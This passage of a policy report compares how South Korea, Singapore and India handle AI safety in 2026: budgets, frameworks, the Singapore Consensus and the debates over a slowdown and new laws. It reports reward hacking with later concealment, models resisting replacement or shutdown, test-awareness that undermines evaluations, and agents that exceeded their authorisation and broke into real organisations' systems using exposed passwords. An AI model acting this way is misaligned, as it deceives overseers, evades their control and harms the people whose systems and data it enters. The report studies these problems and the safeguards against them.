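Amodei published his call to slow down on 12 September 2026, and Bae answered it in a social media post four days later. He wrote that slowing down was an entirely different matter for a country already ahead than for one that had to catch up and create new markets at the same time. The Korea Times' *Korea cannot afford to slow down AI development* (2026) reports that he feared countries without frontier models would fall behind in industry, national security and growth. He also said that work on safety and trust must keep pace with the technology. 정 (2026), in *[이슈플러스] AGI 향해 질주하는 AI…속도조절론 속 한국 해법은 '안전한 가속'*, had already called this combination "safe acceleration".

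Ha's committee held a seminar on the slowdown debate in Seoul on 1 October. Ha accepted that AI had become more dangerous, but thought it more important to find a way for Korea to become a leading country. Under the committee's plan, Korea would build up its own frontier capability and speed up verification and control even more (박, 2026, *국가AI전략위 “AI 속도조절 없다”…역량 키우며 검증·통제 강화 제안*).

The speakers did not all agree on what had to come first. According to iNews24, Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, warned that a slowdown in Korea alone would lock in the gap with American companies and deepen dependence on them. He said Korea should first acquire AI that can improve itself, and only then consider safeguards and slowing down in line with the rest of the world. Lee Han-ul of the security company AIM Intelligence wanted Korea to be able to evaluate and control models independently while it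 pursued international cooperation. Choi Dae-seon, who directs an AI safety research centre at Soongsil University, doubted the law because he thought neither its high-impact category nor its compute threshold captures the risk of frontier systems, which are becoming more general and less predictable.

Kim's sequence is the hardest to reconcile with the warning that prompted the seminar. Amodei wanted extra time before models reached critical levels of capability, and he fears self-improving AI most. If he is right, safeguards would come too late if they were introduced after AI began improving itself.

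On 6 November, the committee created a task force on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and gave it until June 2027 to propose ten additions to the national action plan. At the same meeting, it adopted principles for future AI laws, under which ministries should amend existing acts before writing new ones and keep the rules predictable for business, but act immediately when there is both a confirmed danger to life or basic rights and a clear gap in the law.

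OhmyNews reports the committee's count of AI bills introduced since the current National Assembly opened in 2024. Of the 274 bills the committee sorted by purpose, 157 would promote the development or adoption of AI, 102 deal with misuse and 15 with safety and trust. Sponsoring a bill takes little effort, so the count is a fair guide to what legislators consider worth sponsoring. They care a good deal about people misusing AI, but have written far fewer bills on the safety of the systems themselves.

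### The safety budget

The promise of faster verification can be checked against the budget. *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (박, 2026) reports figures that Lee Ju-hee, a member of parliament for the governing Democratic Party, obtained from the science ministry and published on 6 October 2026. Of the 9.43 trillion won that the ministry proposed to spend on AI in 2027, 6.149 trillion would go to performance and infrastructure, such as models, computing and data, and 27.4 billion (0.3%) to safety and trust. The ratio between the two is 224 to 1, up from 36 to 1 in 2024.

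The committee had said it would speed up verification more than capability. The safety budget had grown from zero in 2023 and would grow by another 36% in 2027, but spending on performance and infrastructure would grow by 116%. Those rates imply that performance and infrastructure received about 141 times as much as safety in 2026.

The ratio is still a crude measure, because chips cost far more than testers. A single chip purchase accounts for 3.85 trillion won, and without it the 2027 ratio falls to 84 to 1. The ratio also doesn't show how much of the new computing power evaluators will be able to use.

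The safety figure also depends on what the ministry counts as safety. The 27.4 billion won covers model evaluation and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), but also deepfakes, ethics and impact assessments, so the amount available for studying loss of control is smaller still. However, the ministry put its plan to develop AI that detects and repels hacking under frontier technology. Another member of parliament put the ministry's spending against hacking at 1.6% of its AI budget for 2026 (강 (2026), in *과기정통부, AI 예산 5조…해킹 대응 예산은 고작 1.6%*). That is about 80 billion won, roughly three times the safety budget proposed for 2027. The figure also leaves out spending by other ministries, which control 43% of the government's AI money.

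Parliament passed the budget on 2 December and kept the ministry's AI spending at 9.4 trillion won, according to The Korea Times' *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year* (2026). The ministry released only about two pages of detail, according to SBS's *내년 과기정통부 예산 29.7조…'AI 대전환' 확대*, so the ratio of 224 to 1 describes the proposal and may not match the final budget. The ratio cannot have changed much unless officials moved money between programmes, because Parliament added 81.5 billion won to the ministry's entire budget. Even if all of that had gone to AI safety, the ratio would still be about 56 to 1.

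Few people in the industry complained. The companies and academics quoted in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"* (김, 2026) asked the state to buy Korean AI, help small firms, support software and fund basic research. None of them asked for more money to test models, though one professor mentioned liability for mistakes, privacy and transparency as problems companies face when they adopt AI.

### The government and its critics

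The government's main argument against a slowdown is sound when applied to a pause by Korea alone. Such a pause would do little for the world's safety, since the most dangerous models are American. It would also do Korea considerable harm, because its companies start so far behind. Private investment in AI there was less than 1% of the American figure in 2025.

Some supporters of South Korea's position also question the motives behind calls for a slowdown. Lee Kwang-hyung, a former president of KAIST, South Korea's leading science university, told Seoul Shinmun that concern about future risks was mixed with a wish to protect the leading companies from latecomers. He expects countries to create an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency if AI ever seriously threatens humanity's survival, and he takes today's fierce competition as a sign that it does not yet. That inference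 is weak, since rivals can race towards something dangerous because none wants to stop alone, which is also the reason Korean officials give for not stopping.

The larger problem is that Amodei had called for a coordinated slowdown among companies and governments, not for Korea to stop alone, as the Korea Times editorial *Seoul must weigh in on AI risks* points out. The editorial urged Seoul to help bring the United States and China together and to check whether its own safeguards were adequate. Bae's post explains why a country that is catching up should not slow down alone, but leaves open whether Korea would join if the leaders agreed to slow down. Kim Sung-hoon, at least, would consider a slower pace once Korea had caught up.

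Domestic critics mostly accept the race and object to how little the state has prepared for it. Cho Hyun-suk, an editor at the newspaper JoongAng Ilbo, asked who should assess the risks of AI, whether existing safety measures are sufficient, and who will be responsible for an accident. He said he had yet to see a Korean policymaker determined to find out. The Basic Act partly answers these questions by requiring developers of the largest models to assess the risks themselves and report to the minister, although these developers also have the most to lose from a bad result.

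Ha Min-hoe, a management consultant, finds the refusal to slow down understandable. But she complains in Newspim that the Act requires incident reports only for very large models, while most of the agents people use fall below the threshold. She would extend reporting to agents and let companies share near misses without fear of punishment, as airlines do. She also argues that no country yet leads in the technology for checking and controlling agents, so Korea could take the lead. The Korean AI safety institute already tests agents jointly with Singapore.

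Several members of parliament want to close the same gap by law. One bill from August 2026 would let the state designate and supervise models that endanger national security or public safety. Another, from June, would make companies set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) lists both among nine amendments proposed in about six weeks, some of which would loosen the Act's rules on labels and training data. Big business is pushing for narrower and clearer duties. According to *한경협 "사내 업무용 AI 규제 명확히 해야"…19개 개선 건의* (조), the Federation of Korean Industries has sent the ministry 19 requests, including more precise rules for high-performance AI and more predictability about any extension of the law.

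After Lee Ju-hee published her figures, the ministry said it would announce safety measures in December (이데일리's *與이주희 "AI 가속페달만 밟나" 질타…과기부, 12월 안전대책 발표(종합)* (2026)). A lower compute threshold, or a duty based on a model's capabilities, would bring Korean developers under the frontier rule while their models are still behind the American ones. If the threshold stays where it is, the rule will not apply to them until the government's project succeeds.

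## How did Singapore come to work on both kinds of risk?

Singapore has no general AI law and trains no frontier model. Its government began working on catastrophic risk through its work on AI testing. It had built tools for checking ordinary AI products, and in 2025 it invited scientists from the United States, China and elsewhere to agree on the safety research that more capable systems need. The research they listed included work on loss of control, more than a year before Prime Minister Lawrence Wong signed an international statement about that risk in September 2026. Singaporean officials still consider criminals who use AI the greater danger today.

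### Guidance for companies

The government published its first Model AI Governance Framework in January 2019. In it, the government asked companies to make AI decisions explainable, transparent and fair, and to base how closely a person supervises each use on how likely and how severe a mistake would be. A framework for generative AI followed in May 2024. It covers nine areas, including research on safety and alignment (making models behave as intended).

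The third framework, from January 2026, covers AI agents. It recommends that organisations limit what an agent can access and do, require human approval for riskier actions, test the agent before deployment and monitor it afterwards, according to CNA's *Existing safeguards by AI companies insufficient as models grow more capable*. These controls would also help against an agent that exceeds its instructions. But the framework is for organisations that deploy agents, and the break-ins of July 2026 began in the developers' own tests.

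All three frameworks are voluntary. In July 2026 the Ministry of Digital Development and Information, MDDI (2026), told Parliament that existing laws already cover many AI risks. For example, employers that use AI will have to comply with the upcoming Workplace Fairness Act, and the police can act against AI-enabled scams under a law on online crime. The government has legislated for narrow problems, such as manipulated videos of election candidates. When a member of Parliament asked in February how it would audit models against the frameworks, MDDI (2026) replied that testing standards were still developing.

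The guidance also has an economic purpose. The Singapore government's *NAIS update*, a revision of the national AI strategy, warns that most businesses are still experimenting with AI and that a few firms and countries could pull far ahead of the rest. Officials hope that companies will use AI more if they have a way to check it.

### How AI Verify tests for fairness

AI Verify is the government's main tool for such checks. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the agency behind the frameworks, launched the software in 2022 and made it open source a year later. Companies run it on their own models. According to an AI Verify Foundation tutorial that uses sample credit data, the standard report on a model that sorts cases into categories requires three tests, for fairness, robustness and explainability.

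The fairness test begins with a choice. There are more than 20 measures of fairness, and no model can satisfy them all at once, so the software asks the user three questions. The AI Verify Foundation works through them for a model that predicts which job applicants will be hired:

1. What counts as fair? The employer chooses correct predictions over equal representation or the avoidance of wrong ones.
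2. Whose outcome matters most? The employer chooses qualified people who get the opportunity.
3. Does the final decision depend heavily on the model? It does not, because a person reviews each case.

These answers lead to a measure called true positive rate parity. For each gender, the software calculates

true positive rate = qualified applicants the model recommends ÷ all qualified applicants

and compares the results. Suppose a model produced these invented figures:

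| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants recommended | 80 | 60 |
| Unqualified applicants recommended | 20 | 15 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 60% |
| Share of recommendations that are correct | 80% | 80% |

On the employer's chosen measure, the model is 20 percentage points worse for qualified women than for qualified men. Measured only by how often its recommendations are right, it shows no difference between the sexes. The result therefore depends on how the employer answered the questions, and the employer has an interest in a good result. The output described in the AI Verify Foundation's *Fairness Metrics Toolbox for Classification* gives a figure for each group but sets no pass mark. The foundation's guide also appears to have swapped the definitions of false-negative and false-positive rates, so users should check them.

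This method works because somebody already knows which applicants were qualified. Testers have no list of right answers for whether an agent would use a stolen password, so they have to build a situation in which the agent could use one.

Singapore also tried to make its tools fit other countries' rules. In October 2023 IMDA and the American standards agency NIST finished mapping AI Verify onto NIST's risk framework. In a parliamentary reply, the government cited this work and the Bletchley Declaration as part of its support for international alignment. The reply is reproduced in the Leader of the Opposition's *Government’s Approach and Policy on Governing Safe and Responsible Artificial Intelligence Development* (2023).

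### The Singapore Consensus of 2025

On 26 April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to discuss AI safety research. They came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, from Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and from several governments. The Japanese and South Korean AI safety institutes sent staff, but the list of contributors includes no Indian institution. The meeting led to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), which appeared in May.

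A committee of eight researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Xue Lan, wrote the first draft. They drew on earlier research agendas and on the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment chaired by Bengio and backed by 33 governments. All participants received the draft, and the committee revised it over several rounds of comments to keep what most participants could accept. Participants contributed as individuals, so the text does not commit their employers or governments.

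The document divides research into three parts. The first, risk assessment, covers finding out what a model can do and how much harm might follow, including ways for outside auditors to examine a model without exposing its secrets. The second covers building trustworthy systems, for which developers need to specify how a system should behave, check that this is what people want, and verify that the finished system does it. As an example of how this can fail, Song and colleagues describe a model that found weaknesses in the way its programming work was scored, wrote "let's hack" and passed the tests without solving the problems. When the developer trained it to avoid such plans, it learned to conceal them.

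The third part, control, covers monitoring, off-switches and emergency response for systems already in use. It has a separate section on systems that might resist control, in which the researchers ask how weaker systems could supervise stronger ones and how to build an agent with no incentive to stop people from switching it off.

Song and colleagues define loss of control strictly, as a situation with "no clear path to regaining control". The break-ins of July 2026 would probably not meet this definition, because the companies could still shut their agents down. People might passively hand over control, or a system might undermine it in pursuit of its own goals. To assess the danger, researchers have to measure both a system's abilities, such as evading oversight or acquiring computing resources, and how often it uses them against its developers' wishes. The 2025 text concludes that systems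 at the time could not cause a loss of control, though some had used limited abilities of this kind in tests, for instance to avoid being replaced.

The participants agreed on which research to do, but not on how likely loss of control is. The document quotes the International AI Safety Report, which found that some experts thought loss of control implausible within the next several years, some thought it likely, and others thought it unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. The organisers helped the participants agree by leaving out policy research and looking for work that rivals could share with little disadvantage to themselves, as Boeing and Airbus share information on aviation safety. For example, an American laboratory and a Chinese one can both want a better test for deception while disagreeing about whether anyone should slow AI development.

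### What the 2026 meeting added

The exchange met again on 18 and 19 May 2026, with participants from 13 countries. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, opened it by warning that countries may come to rely on systems they do not control and cannot fully inspect. She wanted Singapore to "build resilience, not fear" (Teo (2026), in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*).

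*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) made resilience a fourth part of the research agenda, because misuse and malfunctions had grown despite efforts to prevent them. The 2025 agenda had covered resilience only in a short passage in the part on control. The 2026 agenda calls for research on faster software repairs, incident response and the screening of DNA orders. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent only the access its task requires and making sure people can interrupt it.

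The new text also has more evidence on loss of control, including tests of whether models can copy themselves and whether they resist shutdown. Bengio and colleagues say these results are early evidence about separate abilities and do not show that current systems could cause a full loss of control. They also add the possibility that people deliberately release highly autonomous agents, and report credible fears that some could become a "goal-oriented invasive species in cyberspace".

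The researchers found that some models now recognise a test and change their behaviour, which a hiring model tested in AI Verify cannot do. This is their most awkward finding for Singapore, which relies on testing. Apollo Research, which evaluates models for developers, found that Claude 4.6 remarked on being tested so often that Apollo's evaluations could not give reliable evidence of how well aligned the model was. The researchers therefore asked for evaluations that stay reliable when the model knows it is being tested, and for ways to check AI systems that developers use to supervise other AI.

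### The leaders' statement of September 2026

Wong moved from research to diplomacy on 22 September, when he announced his support for a statement that Norway's prime minister and Finland's president had launched the day before. The official text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), mentions recent cases of AI systems getting around testing safeguards and entering real systems without permission. It makes three demands:

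- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- Members of the United Nations should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

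At the launch on 21 September, the official list had 22 signatories, from 20 countries and the European Commission. Wong was on it, but nobody signed for Japan, South Korea or India. The statement remains open to other leaders. Singapore was the only signatory from East, South or South-East Asia. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* wrongly calls it the only Asian country involved, but Kazakhstan, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates also signed.

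Wong said that AI "must always remain under human control and oversight". His signature on the statement is stronger evidence of concern than Singapore's participation at Bletchley in 2023, because nearly every major AI power backed the Bletchley declaration, while neither the United States nor China backed this one. Signing otherwise required little of Singapore. The statement does not include a call for a slowdown, and Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that it is not binding and leaves the thresholds undefined.

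### The reply on extinction-level risk

In a written reply to members of Parliament on 6 October, Teo said the government neither dismisses "catastrophic or even extinction-level" risks nor assumes that they will happen, according to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses*. She said the government would watch the evidence, build the technical ability to understand advanced systems, and work with other countries on severe risks as the evidence develops.

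The tone had changed since February, when a member asked about the damage that "rogue sentient AI" might do to defence, finance and transport. MDDI (2026) began its answer by saying that there was no evidence that today's systems are sentient, and that the government had not specifically studied the matter. The two questions were different, since a system can escape control without being sentient. But between the two replies, the laboratories had disclosed their break-ins and several of their leaders had called for a slower pace.

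The 2025 Singapore Consensus warns that early measures may prove unnecessary, but that waiting for clear evidence may leave a society unprepared or make it too late to act. Teo's reply partly addresses this problem, because building the capacity to test models is useful whatever the evidence shows. Her government has not said what evidence would lead it to do more.

Other officials put misuse first. Singapore's chief AI officer, He Ruimin, told a forum on 24 September that bad people with capable models were "probably worse today" than AI running out of control (The Straits Times' *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (2026)). On 7 October Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state in Teo's ministry, warned Parliament about criminals who adapt models that anyone can download. He also said that doomsday narratives should not paralyse firms (The Straits Times'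 *No report of rogue AI agents attacking S’pore government agencies*).

Teo addresses both concerns. In a post on 2 October, she wrote that an agent could cause harm without any malicious user, by misunderstanding an instruction or pursuing a goal in a way nobody intended. Her example was a shopping agent that a website tricks into buying the wrong things. This failure is milder than the ones in the Singapore Consensus, where a system may work against its supervisors, but the example makes the subject familiar to companies that already use agents.

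### Is Singapore a bridge between rivals?

Singaporean ministers present their country as a place where competitors can work out common rules. At the September forum, organised by a group that promotes business ties with China, Tan said that countries did not need identical laws, but did need enough agreement on evaluation, safeguards and incident reporting that "competition does not become recklessness". He said Singapore itself should aim to turn AI capability into economic and social value, and compared this with its rise as a financial centre. He said Singapore had become one because companies and investors from around the world could operate there with confidence, not because of the size of its own market.

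As a small state, Singapore has much to gain from acting as a bridge between the United States and China. It buys its most capable models from abroad, and in June 2026 American export controls cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models. Asked about this, MDDI (2026) said that export controls and geopolitics would continue to shape access to frontier AI, and that Singapore would keep a range of suppliers. It added that most users did not need the very best models. If the American and Chinese markets split completely, Singapore would have fewer suppliers to choose from and less business to host.

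It is harder to show that Singapore has changed how others behave. The best evidence is who attends its meetings. In 2025 the Chinese contributors to the Consensus came mainly from universities and research institutes. In 2026 the list also included people from Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group, alongside OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and an official from India's IT ministry. Few other documents on loss of control have contributors from so many competing companies.

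Attendance did not prevent the following year's failures. Bengio and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods are not enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them. OpenAI has praised the work of Singapore's AI safety institute, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*. However, there is no public sign that a laboratory has delayed or altered a model because of the Consensus. Meanwhile, American and Chinese officials spoke directly with each other in September about a channel for their concerns about AI, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026).

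Singapore has more influence where companies need its permission to do business. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the financial regulator, is working with Ant International, Mastercard and Visa on a common way to identify AI agents that make payments. Ant International grew out of a Chinese company and the other two are American, so the project brings together companies with roots in both countries on a practical problem, though it concerns fraud and liability far more than catastrophic risk.

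### Why Singapore does not require access to models

The statement Wong signed says that evaluators should have enough access to assess a model's risks. Two weeks later, Teo told Parliament that Singapore asks frontier developers for information and access where appropriate, but does not require them to provide it. The two positions do not formally conflict, because the statement calls on companies to provide access and does not say that governments must compel them.

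Teo gave two reasons for not requiring access to models: access alone does not fully reveal the risks, and a rigid rule could lead companies to share less. The first is true but a poor argument against a requirement, because if testers also need to know how a developer trained and monitored a model, the government could require that information too. The second is more convincing, because a company that has to hand over a model may provide only what the law specifies and stop the informal conversations in which its staff explain what worried them.

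Singapore's limited bargaining power probably matters too, though Teo did not cite it. A developer could withdraw from a market of about six million people more easily than from the European Union. But size cannot be the whole explanation, because a government can set conditions on the use of foreign products. Teo often points out that Singapore must care about aircraft safety although neither Boeing nor Airbus is Singaporean (Teo, in *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level*). In March 2019, after two crashes, Singapore suspended flights by Boeing's 737 MAX before the American regulator did. Singapore has not claimed a similar power over AI models, and a ban would be less effective for models that people can download.

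Teo has said that AI will in time need a safety regime like civil aviation's, according to The Straits Times' *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*. Her October reply suggests that it might start with essential services and other high-risk uses, for which the government is studying more rigorous testing, tighter deployment controls and independently verifiable evidence that safeguards work. Such rules could apply to Singapore's own banks, hospitals and power companies, which the state already regulates. A hospital that needed this evidence would have to get much of it from the developer, and could refuse to buy a model without it.

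## What does India put first in AI policy?

Indian governments have put access to AI first. They want the country to have enough chips, data and trained people to use AI widely and build some of it, and they regard being left out as a harm in itself. Loss of control has appeared in India's official guidance since November 2025, but with little emphasis. In October 2026 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that AI had become risky enough to need a law, and that people must have a way to stop systems that "go out of control".

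### "AI for All" and the IndiaAI Mission

NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, published a national AI strategy in June 2018 under the slogan "AI for All". NITI Aayog chose five fields with large social needs: health care, agriculture, education, cities and transport. It hoped that systems that worked in India would suit other developing countries. The strategy's ethics chapter covered biased data, decisions nobody could explain, privacy, and who should be liable when a system causes harm. It did not cover loss of control, which is unsurprising for a text written four years before ChatGPT.

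The cabinet turned the slogan into a spending programme in March 2024, when it approved the IndiaAI Mission with 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.25 billion) over five years. Computing received the most, 45.6 billion rupees. A centre for developing Indian models received 19.7 billion and finance for start-ups 19.4 billion, while skills, applications and datasets shared most of the rest. "Safe and trusted AI" received about 0.2 billion rupees, or 0.2% of the total. South Korea's science ministry proposed a similar share for 2027, and the same caution applies to comparing spending on chips with spending on testers. But the amount is also small in absolute terms, at about half a million dollars a year, enough for a modest research team.

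The Mission has mainly produced shared infrastructure. By June 2026 it offered over 45,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, according to Mint's *AI governance* (2026). Kumari, in *Why India needs to keep its AI push going*, reports that the government had picked 20 proposals for Indian models, the largest of which include one with 105 billion parameters from the start-up Sarvam. By July it had allocated 9.3 million hours of chip time. At 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, a reasonable rate for a recent chip, that makes

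9.3 × 10<sup>6</sup> hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> ≈ 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

If a single developer had used all of it on one model, the model would have reached only 13% of the threshold for South Korea's frontier duty.

### Six risks, with loss of control fifth

A committee appointed by the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) wrote the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, which the ministry released in November 2025. The committee adopted seven principles, or *sutras*, from a report on AI in finance for India's central bank. It explained that one of them, "Innovation over Restraint", means putting responsible innovation before caution, "all other things being equal". Read literally, the principle applies only when other considerations are equal, so a minister could still choose restraint when the danger is large.

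The committee listed six kinds of risk, in this order:

1. malicious use, such as deepfakes and attacks on AI systems
2. bias and discrimination, for example in hiring
3. lack of transparency, such as using personal data without consent
4. systemic risks, meaning disruption to the supply of AI from market concentration, geopolitical instability or changes in regulation
5. loss of control, which could disturb public order and safety
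6. threats to national security, including cyberattacks on infrastructure and autonomous weapons.

The order is weak evidence of priority, since no Indian government would rank national security last. The opening overview is stronger evidence, because the committee named the other five kinds of risk there but left out loss of control. The government's principal scientific adviser, Ajay Kumar Sood, did not mention it in his preface either, though he named deepfakes, misinformation, bias and threats to national security.

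Later in the document, the committee did warn that AI systems might coordinate through covert protocols and cause "disruptive loss of control". It wanted people to be able to override a system at critical decision points, and automatic circuit breakers to step in where people are too slow, as in high-speed trading. Although it generally preferred voluntary measures, it recommended requiring human oversight, especially in critical infrastructure. These safeguards suit a bank or power company that uses AI, but they would do little about an agent that breaks out of its developer's own test, as OpenAI's did eight months later.

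The committee concluded that India could deal with many of the risks through existing laws and did not need a separate AI law "given the current assessment of risks". It left room for new laws if the risks changed.

### The case for development first

Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, wrote in his foreword to the guidelines that a few global players hold most of the world's computing power, data and models. This leads to the idea that exclusion is itself a harm. Suppose an AI tool could read chest X-rays in a district without a radiologist, and a rule delays it by two years. Some patients will die of diseases the tool would have caught, but nobody will record their deaths as harms from AI. A list of harms that covers only what AI systems do therefore omits the harm from delay. The committee's fourth category partly corrects this by treating an interruption in the supply of AI as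 a risk.

The committee also wanted officials to judge risk from Indian evidence. It proposed a national database where organisations could report AI incidents without fear of penalties, and a risk classification based on those reports. Some of its examples are risks that European or American regulators could easily miss. For instance, models that analyse medical scans could reveal the sex of a foetus and so help parents who want to abort a girl illegally. The committee gave special attention to women targeted by pornographic deepfakes and to people from marginalised communities. Evaluators in India would also need to check for bias by caste and across the country's many languages, which tests designed for American users seldom cover.

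Another argument is that rules made by rich countries could freeze the gap between them and everyone else. If states capped AI at its present level, American and Chinese companies would keep their lead and latecomers could not catch up. India has long made a similar argument about nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises only states that tested a weapon before 1967 as nuclear powers, and India never joined because it considered the treaty discriminatory.

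In June 2026, American export controls on two of Anthropic's models gave Indians a new example of the risk of relying on foreign AI. Mint's *India's quest for sovereign AI is off to a splendid start*, an opinion article, points out that the order made no distinction between a bank in Mumbai and a hospital in Nairobi. Access later returned, but any Indian institution that had built its work around the models had to stop because of a foreign government's decision. This supports the argument for Indian models. It is weaker support for arguments against safety rules, because the order restricted who could use the models and did not stop anyone from building one.

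### How the summits moved from "safety" to "impact"

India had a chance to present these priorities to other governments when it hosted a global AI summit in February 2026. Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, describes it as the fourth such summit and the first in the global South. The Bletchley meeting was called the AI Safety Summit, and the Seoul meeting that followed had a broader agenda. France called the Paris meeting of February 2025, which Prime Minister Narendra Modi co-chaired, the AI Action Summit, and India called its own the AI Impact Summit.

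The sharpest public argument about this change took place at the Paris summit. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity because it had not dealt urgently enough with the risks of fast-improving models. Britain refused to sign the final statement, partly because it thought the text did too little on national security. Indian officials had another reason to welcome the change. A summit about impact concerns every country that might use AI, whereas one about frontier safety mostly concerns the few countries with frontier companies.

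The AI Impact Summit declaration (2026) has seven themes. Wider access to AI resources comes first, then economic growth and social good. "Secure and trusted AI" is third, followed by science, social empowerment, skills and energy efficiency. In its section on security, the declaration recognises the importance of secure systems, voluntary industry-led measures, and policies that enable innovation. It names no particular danger and does not mention loss of control. In Seoul 21 months earlier, India and other governments had agreed on a statement about models that might evade human oversight.

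The printed list has 89 endorsers, including all four countries in this comparison, China and Russia. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of 91. The United States and Britain, which had refused to sign in Paris, endorsed the New Delhi text. Every initiative in it is voluntary, which made it easy to endorse, so an endorsement is weak evidence of how a government views catastrophic risk. Norway and Finland also endorsed the declaration, and seven months later their leaders launched the call for control of frontier models that Singapore's prime minister signed and India's did not.

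### Mythos as a danger and a tool

Indian ministers reacted quickly to Claude Mythos Preview. In April, Vaishnaw and the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, held a meeting about the danger to banks. Sitharaman told the banks' association to set up a joint mechanism for responding to attacks, according to *Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model* in The Indian Express.

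By the summer the government also feared not having access to Mythos. On 13 July Krishnan said that access was a high priority and that India was negotiating with the American government and the companies. Business Standard's *Access to Mythos a priority, but India using other AI models too* reports that the national cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, was meanwhile using other models to search code for flaws. The agency believed these models had 60–70% of Mythos's capability.

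CERT-In received access by November but used the model only for small experiments. An official told The Indian Express that the agency was wary of sending sensitive data about government systems and infrastructure to a model on somebody else's servers. This worry is also about control, but by a foreign company over Indian data rather than over an AI's behaviour.

### The break-ins reach India

CERT-In published an advisory about the second kind of problem on 15 October. AI developers had told the agency that their models had reached the live systems of Indian organisations during research and testing. The models had exceeded their authorisation, used exposed passwords and connection settings, and opened business records containing personal information (The Indian Express' *How rogue AI agents targeted Indian firms and accessed sensitive data*). The newspaper later reported that the agents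 belonged to Anthropic and OpenAI.

None of the organisations had noticed the intrusions. They found out only because the developers discovered them in internal reviews and chose to report them. This exposes a weakness in the plan to judge risk from Indian evidence. Indian officials now have such evidence for agents that exceed their instructions, but it came from voluntary disclosures by foreign companies, and officials cannot tell how many cases those companies missed or did not report.

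The agency's advice went beyond the 2025 guidelines by covering what developers do before release. It told them to isolate test environments and enforce the limits with network controls rather than instructions to the model. It also said that an agent should shut down automatically if it reaches an outside system or finds a password it has no right to use, and that an independent person should be able to stop it. People worried about losing control of AI would ask for much the same measures, but the agency treated them as cybersecurity measures.

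### No pause, but perhaps a law

Indian officials said little in public about Amodei's call for a slowdown. The clearest response came on 21 September from unnamed sources at MeitY, who saw no reason for India to pause because it was "not at the frontier end". They said they were concerned about safety and that companies already had to report safety incidents to the authorities, according to Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026). The ministry was also tightening the rules on how soon companies must report and what they must include, Kumari notes. In *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026), analysts likewise told CNA that India's more immediate concern was wider adoption and managing its consequences.

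The government had already begun to change its view of legislation. In December 2025 Krishnan said that India planned no dedicated AI law. In July 2026 he said it might need one (Kumar, 2026, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*). On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month. The New Indian Express's *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026) reports that he named deepfakes as a major concern.

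He spoke more broadly at a conference in Delhi on 23 October. Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* reports him as saying that the risks had "crossed a threshold", though the government's bias remained towards innovation. He wanted human control over agents, models, processes and outcomes. According to NDTV's *AI Law In India Soon?* (2026), he also said that human safety had to moderate the race to innovate. He did not explain who would be able to stop a system or how.

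Vaishnaw expected India to help write global principles as one of the world's "top three or top four AI ecosystems", and took the nuclear industry as his model. A month earlier, his ministry had rejected a pause, arguing that India was behind. These descriptions can both be true, because a country can have many engineers and users without having a frontier model. But which one India uses depends on whether it wants a say in the rules or an exemption from them. The nuclear comparison is awkward because India refused to join the main nuclear treaty. That refusal suggests India would support global rules only if they did not permanently divide countries into leaders and followers.

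Officials were still deciding on the design in November. One told Hindustan Times that strict rules from MeitY would affect every industry, so regulators of banking and other critical sectors should set their own (*As it readies AI consultation paper, MeitY weighs sector-specific approach*). On 16 November, NDTV Profit reported, citing unnamed sources, that the government was weighing separate safety requirements for the most powerful models and that the consultation paper was expected in December at the earliest (*AI Models May Need To Pass Tests Before Launch*).

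### Does putting development first mean ignoring catastrophe?

The harm of exclusion is a reason to consider what people lose when AI is delayed. It does not affect how likely a catastrophe is or how bad it would be. It is therefore a strong objection to a rule that would keep a diagnostic tool out of Indian clinics, but hardly a reason to oppose one that makes an American laboratory isolate its test agents. India could support the second kind of rule without giving up anything in the IndiaAI Mission.

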